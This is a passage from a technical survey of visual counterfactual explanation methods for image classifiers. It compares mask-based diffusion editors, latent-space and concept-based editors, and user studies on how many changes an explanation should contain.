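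*Making Heads or Tails*, from 2022, tackles the mismatched body parts. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) favours swaps between cells with similar content and draws replacements from several photographs, so that a wing is more likely to replace a wing. In November 2025, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, narrowed the search further. They use a segmentation model to find the animal and an attribution map to score how much each cell contributed to the original class. The search then considers only high-scoring cells on the animal. They ran all three methods on the same data, with these average numbers of swaps:

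| Data and network | 2019 method | 2022 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Dogs, VGG-16 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

The 2022 method raised the share of swaps between matching body parts from 6.8 to 30.2 percent on birds with ResNet-50. Because it matched body parts, though, it needed more swaps than the original method on the dog photographs. The 2025 method reached 29.1 percent, so its advantage over the 2022 method is that it needs fewer swaps and about half the computing time.

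When Zhang and colleagues added their segmentation and ranking to the 2019 method, its average number of swaps on birds with ResNet-50 also fell, from 3.5 to 3.0. This is surprising because the 2019 method already tries every swap, so a shorter list can't contain a better first swap. If the source photographs were the same, the reduction must come from later swaps, and the original search must often have missed smaller sets.

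### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A patch swap can only use what the second photograph contains. A diffusion model can paint new content to fit its surroundings. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs and have a network predict the noise. At step t the noisy image is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x is the photograph, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats this until the image is clean. Since the network has learned from photographs, the result resembles one.

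To turn this generator into a method for counterfactuals, one changes the procedure as follows:

1. Start from the factual photograph with a moderate amount of noise. The layout survives, but the details are open to change.
2. At each denoising step, compute the classifier's gradient and shift the image slightly in the direction that makes the target class more probable. This is called classifier guidance.
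3. If there is a mask, keep the result of the step only inside it. Outside, put back the factual photograph with as much noise as belongs to that step, so that the two parts match.

The classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is unreliable. DiME, which introduced diffusion models to counterfactual explanation in 2022, therefore denoises the image completely at every step to get a clean version for the classifier. If it starts at step 60, this takes roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the network. Later methods save most of them by solving the formula above for x:

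estimate of x = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · predicted noise) / √ᾱₜ

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1 and ᾱₜ is 0.64. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is (1 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is close to the true 0.5. But if ᾱₜ is 0.04, the same prediction error moves the estimate by 0.49. The shortcut is fast, but its estimates are poor when there is a lot of noise.

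### Masks drawn after or before the edit

ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2023, edits the photograph first and draws the mask afterwards. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) describes its two stages. The first is an adversarial attack, except that a diffusion model adds a little noise to the image and removes it again before the image reaches the classifier. This filters out many of the faint patterns that would otherwise fool the classifier. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty keeps the changes small. In the second stage, ACE marks the pixels that changed most and resets all the others to their original values, so many of the changes become exactly zero. The diffusion model then smooths the transitions.

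ACE's mask marks where the picture changed most, which may not be where the change affected the classifier. Luu and colleagues point out that denoising can restyle an irrelevant background while the classifier's gradients add only tiny changes to the object. The mask would then keep the background changes and discard the changes to the object.

Region-constrained methods set the editable area beforehand. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until the network classified it as a bulbul, another bird. The edit had altered the head, the feathers, the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these alterations could have changed the class, and a viewer is likely to settle on the one they expected. If only the head may be edited and the class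 changes, the viewer at least knows that changing the head was enough.

Sobieski and colleagues' method, RCSB, fills the chosen region with new content, using a model related to diffusion models and trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The region can come from an attribution map, a segmentation model that finds the object by name, or a user who marks it by hand. High attribution values tend to be scattered across the image, so the method divides the image into small squares, adds up the attribution in each and keeps the highest-scoring squares. With a tenth of the image editable, RCSB changed 94.7 to 100 percent of a ResNet-50's decisions on three pairs of ImageNet classes. The ℓ1 version of ACE changed 47 to 85 percent.

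If the region is too small, editing it may not change the decision. Luu and colleagues, who also fix the region in advance, made it smaller with a stricter cut-off on 100 photographs, and the share of changed decisions fell from 100 to 95 percent. A fixed region also can't expand as the edit develops, for example when a closed mouth widens into a smile.

### MaskDiME

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, redraw the mask at every denoising step. The method, released in February 2026, adds noise to the factual photograph up to step 60 of 200 and then repeats the following operations until the image is clean:

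1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss on the current clean estimate. For each pixel, average its absolute value over the three colours.
2. Put the pixels with the highest values into an outer mask: the top 5 percent for smiles and the top 10 percent for all other tasks. Put the top half of those (a quarter on one dataset) into an inner mask. Enlarge both masks slightly to close small gaps.
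3. Inside the outer mask, take one guided denoising step. The guidance combines the classification loss with a penalty on visible differences and a small ℓ1 penalty. Outside the mask, put back the factual photograph with the right amount of noise.
4. Estimate the clean image in one pass. Keep this estimate inside the inner mask and use the factual pixels everywhere else. The classifier sees this image in the next round.

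With a single mask, the clean estimate soon resembles the target class and the classifier's gradient weakens. The two penalties then outweigh it and pull the image back towards the original. The smaller inner mask keeps the gradient strong because the classifier receives only part of the edit.

On a 128 by 128 pixel face image, 5 percent is 819 pixels. The final area can be much larger, because the enlargement uses a 5 by 5 pixel pattern, which can turn one isolated pixel into 25. Guo and colleagues measure sparsity on faces by using a separate network to count how many of 40 attributes, such as glasses or a beard, differ. This count doesn't show how many pixels changed.

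MaskDiME was tested on two collections of faces (CelebA and the sharper CelebA-HQ), two of street scenes, and ImageNet. For the street scenes, the classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, and one edit changed the colour of a traffic light. The last two columns below give Fréchet scores, which are lower for more realistic images.

| Dataset and task | Decisions changed, DiME (%) | Decisions changed, MaskDiME (%) | Fréchet score, MaskDiME | Fréchet score, best rival |
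|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 97.2 | 100 | 0.71 | 1.27 (ACE) |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.0 | 99.4 | 2.51 | 3.04 (RCSB) |
| BDD100K, driving | 90.5 | 100 | 3.19 | 1.02 (ACE) |
| BDD-OIA, driving | 91.7 | 100 | 5.43 | 2.09 (ACE) |
| ImageNet, sorrel and zebra | 0 | 99.7 | 32.5 | 8.0 (RCSB) |

MaskDiME almost always changed the classifier's decision, but it produced the most realistic pictures only for faces. Here, too, leaving most of a picture unchanged improves the Fréchet score.

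On 1,000 CelebA faces, MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, which also estimates the clean image in one pass. Most of the speedup over DiME therefore comes from replacing the nested denoising, and FastDiME had already achieved much of that speedup. MaskDiME also needed about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB.

The mask makes the fast estimate usable. Without a mask, the one-pass version changed only 55.2 percent of decisions. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised this to 100 percent but altered 5.71 attributes per face. A fixed mask reduced the number of altered attributes to 2.98, and redrawing the mask at every step reduced it to 2.66. The full method with two masks altered 2.78 but produced a stronger shift towards the target class. RCSB altered only 2.24 with its fixed region, so an adaptive mask doesn't necessarily give the sparsest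 edit.

### FiRe and CLEAR

Two successors from the same university made the process even faster. FiRe, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the noise at one moderate level and updates the same noisy image up to 15 times. After each update, a specially trained network predicts the clean image in a single pass. Because edits build up over several updates, a half-finished change could be erased if the mask moved to another region. FiRe therefore keeps every region editable once the mask has selected it. A second mask with soft edges determines which changes become visible. The search stops once the classifier's probability for the target class reaches 85 percent.

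*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) works in a latent space to save time. The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that finds the areas of a photograph that support a given class, here the target class. CLEAR keeps the largest connected area among the top-scoring pixels and redraws it at each of 20 steps.

In the latent space, the generator and the classifier may pull the image in different directions. CLEAR splits the classifier's push into a part along the generator's direction and a part perpendicular to it. If the first part points backwards, CLEAR weakens it by

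β = −cos(angle between the two directions) / 0.5, but at most 1

When the cosine is −0.25, half of the opposing part remains. Removing the opposing part completely lowered the share of changed decisions on smiles from 99.6 to 95.6 percent. Keeping all of it raised the number of altered attributes from 1.30 to 2.16.

Decoding the latent image back into pixels causes small changes everywhere, including in areas that CLEAR is not supposed to edit. CLEAR therefore finishes by copying the factual image's pixels back into all areas outside the last mask.

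On CelebA-HQ, the methods compare as follows. Each pair of numbers gives the result for smiles, then for age.

| Method | How it sets the mask | Decisions changed (%) | Attributes altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | no mask | 97.0 / 97.0 | 2.63 / 2.10 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | largest changes, after the edit | 95.0 / 95.0 | 1.56 / 1.53 |
| RCSB | fixed before the edit | 98.9 / 99.4 | 1.22 / 1.47 |
| MaskDiME | gradient, redrawn at each step | 99.4 / 99.6 | 1.41 / 1.82 |
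| FiRe | gradient, remembers earlier regions | 99.9 / 99.9 | 1.22 / 1.46 |
| CLEAR | Grad-CAM, redrawn at each step | 99.6 / 100 | 1.30 / 1.38 |

FiRe was about three times as fast as MaskDiME on CelebA. On CelebA-HQ, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. The two tests used different image sizes, so they don't show whether FiRe or CLEAR is faster. FiRe also needs a new generator for each dataset, while CLEAR and MaskDiME use existing ones. Training the generator for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four processors. FiRe then explains 1,000 decisions in 6.4 minutes, about 13 minutes less than MaskDiME, so a user would need close to 100,000 explanations to make up for the training time.

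Tight masks can make edits less plausible. In real faces, attributes vary together, and a smile may affect more than the mouth. A standard measure on CelebA-HQ compares the altered attributes with these natural correlations, and lower scores are better. For smiles, DiME scored 1.82 without a mask, CLEAR 2.28, FiRe 2.58, MaskDiME 2.67 and RCSB 3.22. Guo and colleagues suggest that MaskDiME's score may be higher because it confines the edit.

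### Predicting age instead of a class

All these methods explain classifiers, so an edit can stop once the predicted class changes. Ha and Bender explain a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. They sought edits that would make the network estimate an age of 80 for young people and 10 for old people, which requires much more editing than changing a class.

They adapted ACE, which edits pixels, and compared it with a method that edits the latent space of an autoencoder that rebuilds the face with a diffusion model. They had to drop ACE's distance penalty because it kept the predicted age from changing enough.

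| | Pixel space | Latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes altered | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Still recognised as the same person (%) | 93.1 | 80.1 |
| Fréchet score | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Disagreement with a second age network | 0.260 | 0.184 |

The pixel edits were sparser and mostly changed texture, for example by adding wrinkles. The latent edits also changed the shape of the face and looked more realistic. They changed the prediction of a second, separately trained network more often, which suggests that they relied less on weaknesses of the first. But on artificial images of a red square on a grey background, the latent method lost the fine noise and had a much worse Fréchet score, 121.9 against 38.1.

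### Random masks also change the decision

MaskDiME places its mask using a gradient, which measures only the effect of very small changes. If the stripes on a zebra's head and flank are interchangeable for the network, the gradient may be close to zero in both places, and the mask will then fall elsewhere. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on ImageNet.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the mask was in the right place. The mask does affect the success rate, since shrinking CLEAR's mask from 5 to 3 percent of the pixels lowered the share of changed smile decisions from 99.6 to 88.0 percent. But Sobieski and colleagues also tested RCSB with irregular masks from another dataset, matched with the photographs at random and covering 10 to 20 percent of the picture. RCSB still changed 87.6, 96.6 and 96.9 percent of the decisions on the three pairs of ImageNet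 classes, compared with 94.7, 100 and 100 percent when a tenth of the picture was selected by attribution.

Sobieski and colleagues present this result as a sign that the method is versatile. It also makes the high success rates of masked methods weak evidence that their masks find the decisive area. Many of the random masks probably covered part of the animal, so the test doesn't show that changing just any region would work. Zeng and colleagues also note in the CLEAR paper that preserving every pixel outside the mask doesn't prove that the mask is correct.

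A mask drawn by the user has a different weakness. A successful edit shows that the masked region can change the decision, but not how many other regions could. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, changing only a cat's snout was enough to change the class to "tiger", but so was changing only its paws. A user who suspected that the network relied on the snout, and masked only that, would have seemed to confirm the suspicion. Sobieski and colleagues also turned an arctic fox into a red fox by changing either its ears and muzzle or its paws and stomach. A user can guard against this by also trying regions of the same size that they expect to be irrelevant.

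Edits inside a user-drawn mask can have surprising effects, as when turning one of two cucumbers in a photograph into a zucchini changed the class of the whole picture. A mask can also keep the generator away from things it draws badly. Sobieski and colleagues, for example, left a hand outside the mask when they changed the species of a snake in a photograph.

### Details the classifier never used

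A mask confines the generator's changes to one region, but some changes within that region may still be unnecessary. To make a mouth smile, the generator may add teeth, creases and a different shade of lipstick, when the teeth alone might have changed the classification. When Zeng and colleagues let FiRe's search continue past its 85 percent early-stopping threshold, it changed the same share of decisions, 99.9 percent, but altered 1.42 attributes per face instead of 1.22. The extra changes raised the classifier's confidence but weren't needed to reach the new class.

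Stopping early prevents only the unnecessary changes that would have come later. Restoring the original pixels patch by patch could remove some of the earlier ones, but MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR have no such pruning step. Pruning would be harder here than in tabular data, because restoring half of an edited tooth produces an implausible image, and the classifier may react to the seam.

Another option is to test a suspicious detail separately. Ha and Bender noticed that their latent method often added glasses to make young people look older. They used a different image editor to add only glasses to several unaltered photographs. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case, so the network did respond to glasses. The sample was small, and the effect seemed stronger for men. The pixel method, which made fewer changes by every count, had mostly altered skin texture.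 Most people would call adding glasses a single change, even though glasses cover many pixels.

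## Faces and objects: changing few concepts instead of few pixels

Making a face look forty years older changes one attribute but most of a portrait's pixels, since it alters the skin, the hair and often the outline. Limiting the edit to a small mask doesn't help because ageing affects several regions. Several methods therefore try to change only a few variables in a latent space, where ideally one variable represents age and another represents glasses.

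### Editing coordinates instead of pixels

These methods use an encoder to turn the photograph into a list of coordinates, change a few of them, and use a generator to turn the new list back into a photograph. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced an early example, StylEx. It uses StyleGAN2, an image generator whose internal coordinates often each control a single attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. StylEx first searches many images for the coordinates that most affect the classifier. For a given photograph, it can then change the most influential of these, then also the next, until the predicted class changes.

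A short list of changed coordinates is readable only if each coordinate has one meaning. Suppose a latent space has one coordinate for hair colour, h, and one for make-up, m. Dyeing the hair changes only h. Another encoder might store the same information as (h + m)/√2 and (h − m)/√2. Dyeing the hair then changes both coordinates, and a sparse edit that changes only the first coordinate alters both the hair and the make-up. Researchers call a latent space disentangled if its coordinates correspond to separate attributes.

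### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, object to the usual goal of finding the smallest realistic change. If a face is already on the boundary between smiling and serious, a faint combination of unrelated pixels may be enough to change the class. A clear change to the mouth is larger but easier to understand. They take three requirements from a 1993 list by Swartout and Moore and adapt them to counterfactuals:

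- Fidelity means that the change is plausible and that the classifier responds to it strongly, rather than because of a local quirk.
- Understandability means that only a few features change in a space that people can interpret.
- Sufficiency means that the user gets several different counterfactuals, since a decision may depend on several features.

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, a second network trained to imitate the original without its local irregularities. It adopts ACE's diffusion filter, ℓ1 penalty and resetting of pixels to their original values. SCE resets pixels at every step, so the changes stay sparse throughout the search, whereas ACE resets them only afterward, which can undo other useful properties of the counterfactual.

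SCE gets different counterfactuals by preventing each new one from changing features that earlier ones changed. In Bender and colleagues' example, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second must keep it. The second removes the hat and leaves the background unchanged, because removing the hat is enough to change the prediction.

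For faces, Bender and colleagues measured sparsity with a separate network that scores 40 attributes. Their sparsity score is 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change. If one attribute changes by 1 and the other 39 change by 0.2 each, the score is 0.8, or 80 percent. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two counterfactuals' changes, so it is zero if both change the same attributes in the same proportions. The table gives all figures as percentages, with SCE first and ACE second.

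| Task | Decisions changed | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 81 / 99 | 76.3 / 78.9 | 72.9 / 19.2 |
| Blond hair | 91 / 51 | 79.3 / 75.8 | 75.5 / 46.6 |
| Smile, with a planted tag | 94 / 34 | 72.5 / 29.3 | 30.9 / 1.8 |
| Brightness of a square | 100 / 3.4 | 95.4 / 99.5 | 95.5 / 0 |
| Tumour in a tissue sample | 53 / 56.5 | 58.0 / 55.0 | 33.6 / 18.6 |

SCE's clearest advantage is diversity. Its sparsity is close to ACE's except on the faces with a planted tag, a mark like a copyright notice added to the corner of photographs so that it correlated with smiling. Even at a sparsity of 79.3 percent, the other 39 attributes changed, on average, about a fifth as much as the one that changed most.

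Sparsity also helps diversity, because two counterfactuals that both change nearly everything can't differ much. When Bender and colleagues removed the ℓ1 penalty and the resets in the test with squares, sparsity fell from 95.4 to 61.7 percent and diversity fell from 95.5 to 6.5 percent.

An edit can alter few attributes and still look strange. In one example, SCE made the classifier rate a face as less smiling by covering the smile with heavy make-up, and in another version by outlining the face in black without changing the smile. Its successor, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), moves the search into the latent space of large pretrained generators, so it can edit larger images without training a generator for each dataset.

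### Directions in a foundation model

SCE's resets and locks work on areas of the image, so they can't separate features that overlap, such as a person's hair colour and apparent sex. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, whose first author is also Bender, edits concepts directly in the representation of a foundation model. This is a large network trained on general data that other systems build on. For example, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, represents a photograph as 768 numbers. The October 2026 method, DiDAE, works as follows:

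1. Compute the photograph's representation z, and find the noise from which a diffusion model, given z, regenerates the photograph. The noise preserves details that z leaves open, such as pose and layout.
2. Choose a direction v from a dictionary of directions, and replace z with z′ = z + δ · v.
3. Set δ so that the photograph's coefficient along v reaches the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images.
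4. Generate a new photograph from z′ and the same noise.

The researchers obtain the dictionary in three ways. If they have labelled attributes, they use orthogonal Procrustes to find perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, they use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the images vary most. These directions may mix meanings, as in the hair and make-up example. On images of a grey square, the decomposition separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed its horizontal and vertical positions. The third way uses a sparse autoencoder, which can find more directions than the representation has numbers.

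To explain a classifier, DiDAE first approximates its output by a linear score, w · z + b. Moving by δ along v changes this score by δ · (w · v), and the sign of w · v shows whether to raise or lower the coefficient along v. If the score is 2 and w · v is −0.5, the edit reaches the decision boundary at δ = 4. If real images allow a change of only 3, moving along v alone won't reach the boundary.

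### Hoyer sparsity

The October study measures sparsity with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity. Let Δ be the list of changes in d coordinates. Its sparsity is

(√d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

When d = 4, √d = 2. The change (1, 0, 0, 0) has an ℓ1 size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of 1, so it scores (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. The change (1, 1, 1, 1) has an ℓ1 size of 4 and an ℓ2 size of 2, so it scores 0. The change (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59.

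The score ignores the size of the change, so an edit of (0.01, 0, 0, 0) also scores 1, even if nobody can see it. The score also depends on the encoder that measures the change. In the earlier example, dyeing the hair gives the same picture in both cases but scores 1 with the encoder that stores hair and make-up separately and 0 with the one that mixes them.

The researchers compared DiDAE with SCE, three other diffusion methods and a diffusion autoencoder (DAE) that moves each image straight across the decision boundary. The classifier had to recognise blond hair, but they had deliberately made sex a spurious cue that predicted hair colour in 98 percent of the training photographs. The first column of results includes only changed decisions that a separately trained copy of the classifier confirmed.

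| Method | Decisions changed (%) | Hoyer sparsity (%) | Diversity (%) | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6 | 20.8 | 0 | 15.6 |
| DiME | 19.5 | 47.4 | 25.0 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 25.0 | 46.7 | 20.1 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 8.4 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 58.9 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 14.3 |

The encoder behind these sparsity figures outputs only two numbers, one for blondness and one for maleness. At DiDAE's score, an edit changes the less affected number about 18 percent as much as the other, and at SCE's score, about 38 percent as much. Because the encoder measures only these two attributes, an edit that also added glasses or replaced the background would not score lower.

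The comparison also favours DiDAE, as the researchers point out, because they trained the measuring encoder on the same labels they used to find DiDAE's directions. On tissue samples, where DiDAE's directions came from a sparse autoencoder without labels, its sparsity was 31.5 percent, behind DiME (47.6) and FastDiME (38.4). With the grey squares it was 75.5 percent, but every other method that changed any decisions was sparser. The only evidence that DiDAE makes the sparsest edits therefore comes from the dataset where it and the encoder used the same labels.

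SCE's sparsity for blond hair was 79.3 percent in the earlier paper and 29.5 percent here. The two papers used different formulas, different encoders and differently trained classifiers, so their scores can't be compared.

DiDAE succeeds less often on faces because the classifier had learned to use both hair colour and sex. If DiDAE changes only the hair, the person's sex still counts towards the original class, and the decision changes about half the time. For some photographs, a valid counterfactual may have to change both concepts.

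### Switching named concepts

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) lets users choose which concepts to change. Its method, C-VCE, adds a concept bottleneck to the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. This layer represents the image as a list of probabilities for named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young". The user switches an entry from 0 to 1 or back, and the rest of the network predicts the noise from the altered list.

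The method exaggerates the effect of the switch. It predicts the noise once with the user's concepts and once with those it infers from the image, and uses

(1 + w) · first prediction − w · second prediction

In the main tests, w is 3, so predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 for the same value combine to give 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. As in MaskDiME, a gradient-based mask, recomputed at each step, limits where the edit applies.

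For smiles, Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a latent-space version of Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method. C-VCE changed the pixels 31 percent less, measured by ℓ1 distance. Its counterfactuals were valid in 97.9 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent for the diffusion method, and a face detector failed on 2.4 percent of its images, compared with 3.8 percent.

They then tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in the training photographs. The older method satisfied the beard classifier in 74.8 percent of cases, although the beards looked pasted on. C-VCE did so in only 1.3 percent. Oueslati and colleagues present this as a strength because C-VCE follows the correlations in its data. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know how a classifier responds to a bearded woman, because C-VCE rarely produces the picture needed to find out.

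Correlations in the training data can also add changes the user didn't ask for. Switching the concept "male" made C-VCE remove make-up but keep the hair length, because make-up is more strongly correlated with sex than hair length is. There can therefore be more visible changes than switched concepts.

Sometimes an explanation should include such side effects. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) explains a classifier that labels faces as young or old, using the concepts "young", "glasses" and "gray hair". When it makes a person old, it averages over whether they would then have glasses or grey hair. For both people in its example, the classifier labelled the aged version as old with a probability of 1. Ageing is a single intervention, though it may change all three concepts.

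### Features from sparse autoencoders

C-VCE needs someone to name and label the concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It expands a network's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and learns to rebuild the activations from the few nonzero ones. This makes the description of each image sparse, but the change between two images is sparse only if few of these features differ.

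In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to expand the 768 activations for each patch of a photograph into 24,576 features. To test a feature, they encoded the activations, changed that feature's value and decoded the result. They also added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so that only the change to the chosen feature altered the activations. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction shifted to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The method doesn't produce an edited picture, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

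People usually infer what a feature means from the images or patches that activate it most. This can be misleading because a network mixes information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports a feature for roaring faces that required eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) turns feature edits back into images, so viewers can see what changes. In the paper's test, a language model had to predict which of two similar photographs activated a feature more strongly. On a bird dataset, it was right 73.0 percent of the time when shown examples with high and low activation, and 74.8 percent when also shown the edited images. The edited images helped in seven of eight such comparisons.

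The edits were less precise than they look in the pictures. Features that describe a patch moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, and features that describe the whole image did so in 87.0 percent. To change a single whole-image feature more selectively than an ordinary gradient step did, Gu and colleagues had to combine changes to about 32 or more patch features at another level of the network.

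The number of changes also depends on the size of the feature list. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explain that a feature for striped bellies may split into one for stripes and one for bellies, while other features merge concepts that often occur together. They used pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute and found that features in longer lists matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Lists of moderate size best balanced the two.

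*SCALE* (November 2026), a method for slides of cancer tissue, doesn't assume that each feature corresponds to one concept. It takes the ten image tiles that activate a feature most, averages all of their features, and moves the slide's representation towards that average. The user sees this as a change to one concept, although many coordinates may change.

### Whether the classifier uses the concept

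An edit can show only concepts that the generator can draw and the dictionary contains, but the classifier may rely on others. For example, *Explaining in Style* notes that a generator trained on retinal photographs may leave out the subtle signs of disease that a classifier uses, because it can produce convincing retinas without them. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with the classifier and penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt image.

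DiDAE's generator and directions are not fitted to the classifier. In the blond-hair test, its dictionary contained two editable directions, blondness and maleness, which were the two cues the researchers had built into the task. If the classifier had relied on glasses, no edit could have revealed this. In C-VCE, the concepts that steer the edits come from its own bottleneck, and a separate classifier checks the result. A successful edit shows that the two models agree on what a smile looks like, which is weak evidence of how the separate classifier recognises one.

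The October study also tested DiDAE with a public dictionary of 6,144 features that had not been fitted to the classifiers. It first approximates the classifier's output using as few of these features as possible, then edits photographs along the direction of each selected feature. It counts an edit as verified only if the real classifier changes its decision on the new photograph and encoding that photograph again shows that the feature moved as intended.

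In one experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by training a classifier on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The water-jet feature ranked first. According to the linear approximation, editing it would change 444 decisions. It changed 109 of the real classifier's decisions, and 92 of these changes were verified. A feature labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted changes, but only 4 were verified. An explanation based only on the latent space would have greatly overstated its influence. However, the researchers had used the water-jet feature to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut.

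Retraining also tests whether the edits show what a classifier relies on. The researchers train the classifier further on edited photographs that change only the spurious cue and keep their original labels. If the edits capture the cue, the classifier should make fewer errors on data in which the cue no longer predicts the class. For blond hair, DiDAE's edits removed 35.5 percent of the errors and SCE's removed 23.4 percent. For the grey squares, SCE's edits removed 90.6 percent and DiDAE's removed 77.0 percent. A drop in errors is stronger evidence than a count of changed decisions, because training on an adversarial pattern would not help the classifier, even if that pattern fools several classifiers.

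The same procedure found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars used a feature labelled "tracks", and 40 edits along it were verified. The edited photographs showed that the label was imprecise, because the feature responded to a central view down a receding track. Many of the edits rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails, so even an edit along one direction was hard to interpret as a single change. Retraining raised average accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, but the original classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 cars pictured with tracks.

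## User studies: how many changes people want

Researchers count changes in pixels, words, columns or concepts, but they usually give the same psychological reason for wanting few of them:

1. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
2. They therefore understand a short explanation better than a long one.
3. The best counterfactual is therefore the one with the fewest changes.

Brughmans and colleagues put the limit at five to nine pieces of information. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, cite the same range as seven plus or minus two, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. But this limit doesn't favor one change over three, since both fit within it. It also matters less when people can reread the list of changes, as they can in a letter from a bank. It applies to items as people group them, not to single pixels.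 Brughmans and colleagues also note that users in some studies preferred more complex explanations.

The conclusion therefore needs evidence from experiments. These can measure preference (which explanation people choose or rate more highly), understanding (whether an explanation helps them predict what the model will do), and ability to act (whether they could carry out the proposed changes).

### Recommended limits and the first tests

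There was little evidence of any kind when Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 counterfactual methods. Only 25 of the papers that introduced these methods included a user study of the method, and only seven compared it with another method in such a study. (The abstract gives the share of methods tested on users as 21 percent, which matches 25 out of all 117 papers in the review.)

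Most researchers called for sparse explanations without saying how many changes they should contain. The few who gave a number suggested anything from one or two changes to between 8 and 30, mostly without evidence from users. Other studies showed that counterfactuals help people in general, but their explanations all changed a single feature, so they couldn't show whether two or three changes would be better.

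The exception was a series of studies at the University of Ulm. According to Keane and colleagues, participants there rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. Keane and colleagues cite two papers for this. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (2020), Förster, Klier and colleagues had 164 participants evaluate explanations from several existing methods. They concluded that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive, but they did not list brevity. Explanations from different methods probably differ in more than their length, so the number of changes may not be what raised the ratings. The second paper, *Fostering Human Agency* (2020), by the same four researchers, mainly describes a process for designing explanation systems around their users.

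Keane and colleagues suggested treating counterfactuals with up to three changes as good until better evidence was available. They also asked researchers to report how many of their counterfactuals change one feature, two features and so on up to five, because an average can hide many long explanations.

### Three changes or six

In the third study from Ulm, *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to sort German houses into eight price ranges using 13 features. They explained its predictions with an adaptation of Wachter and colleagues' 2017 method, which looks for small and sparse changes, and with their own method, which also favours counterfactuals that resemble real houses. On the 51 houses in the study, the adapted method changed a median of three features and the new one a median of six.

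In one example from the new method, a house moves from the €200,000 to €350,000 price range into the €600,000 to €800,000 range when it gets a better state of repair, floor heating, two more parking spaces and seven more square metres of living space.

Forty-six students each saw eight houses paired with counterfactuals. They rated whether the two houses in each pair differed in too many features and whether those differences explained the price. In 63 percent of the comparisons, students were more inclined to say that the new method's counterfactual differed in too many features, but they also found it more suitable as an explanation in 63 percent.

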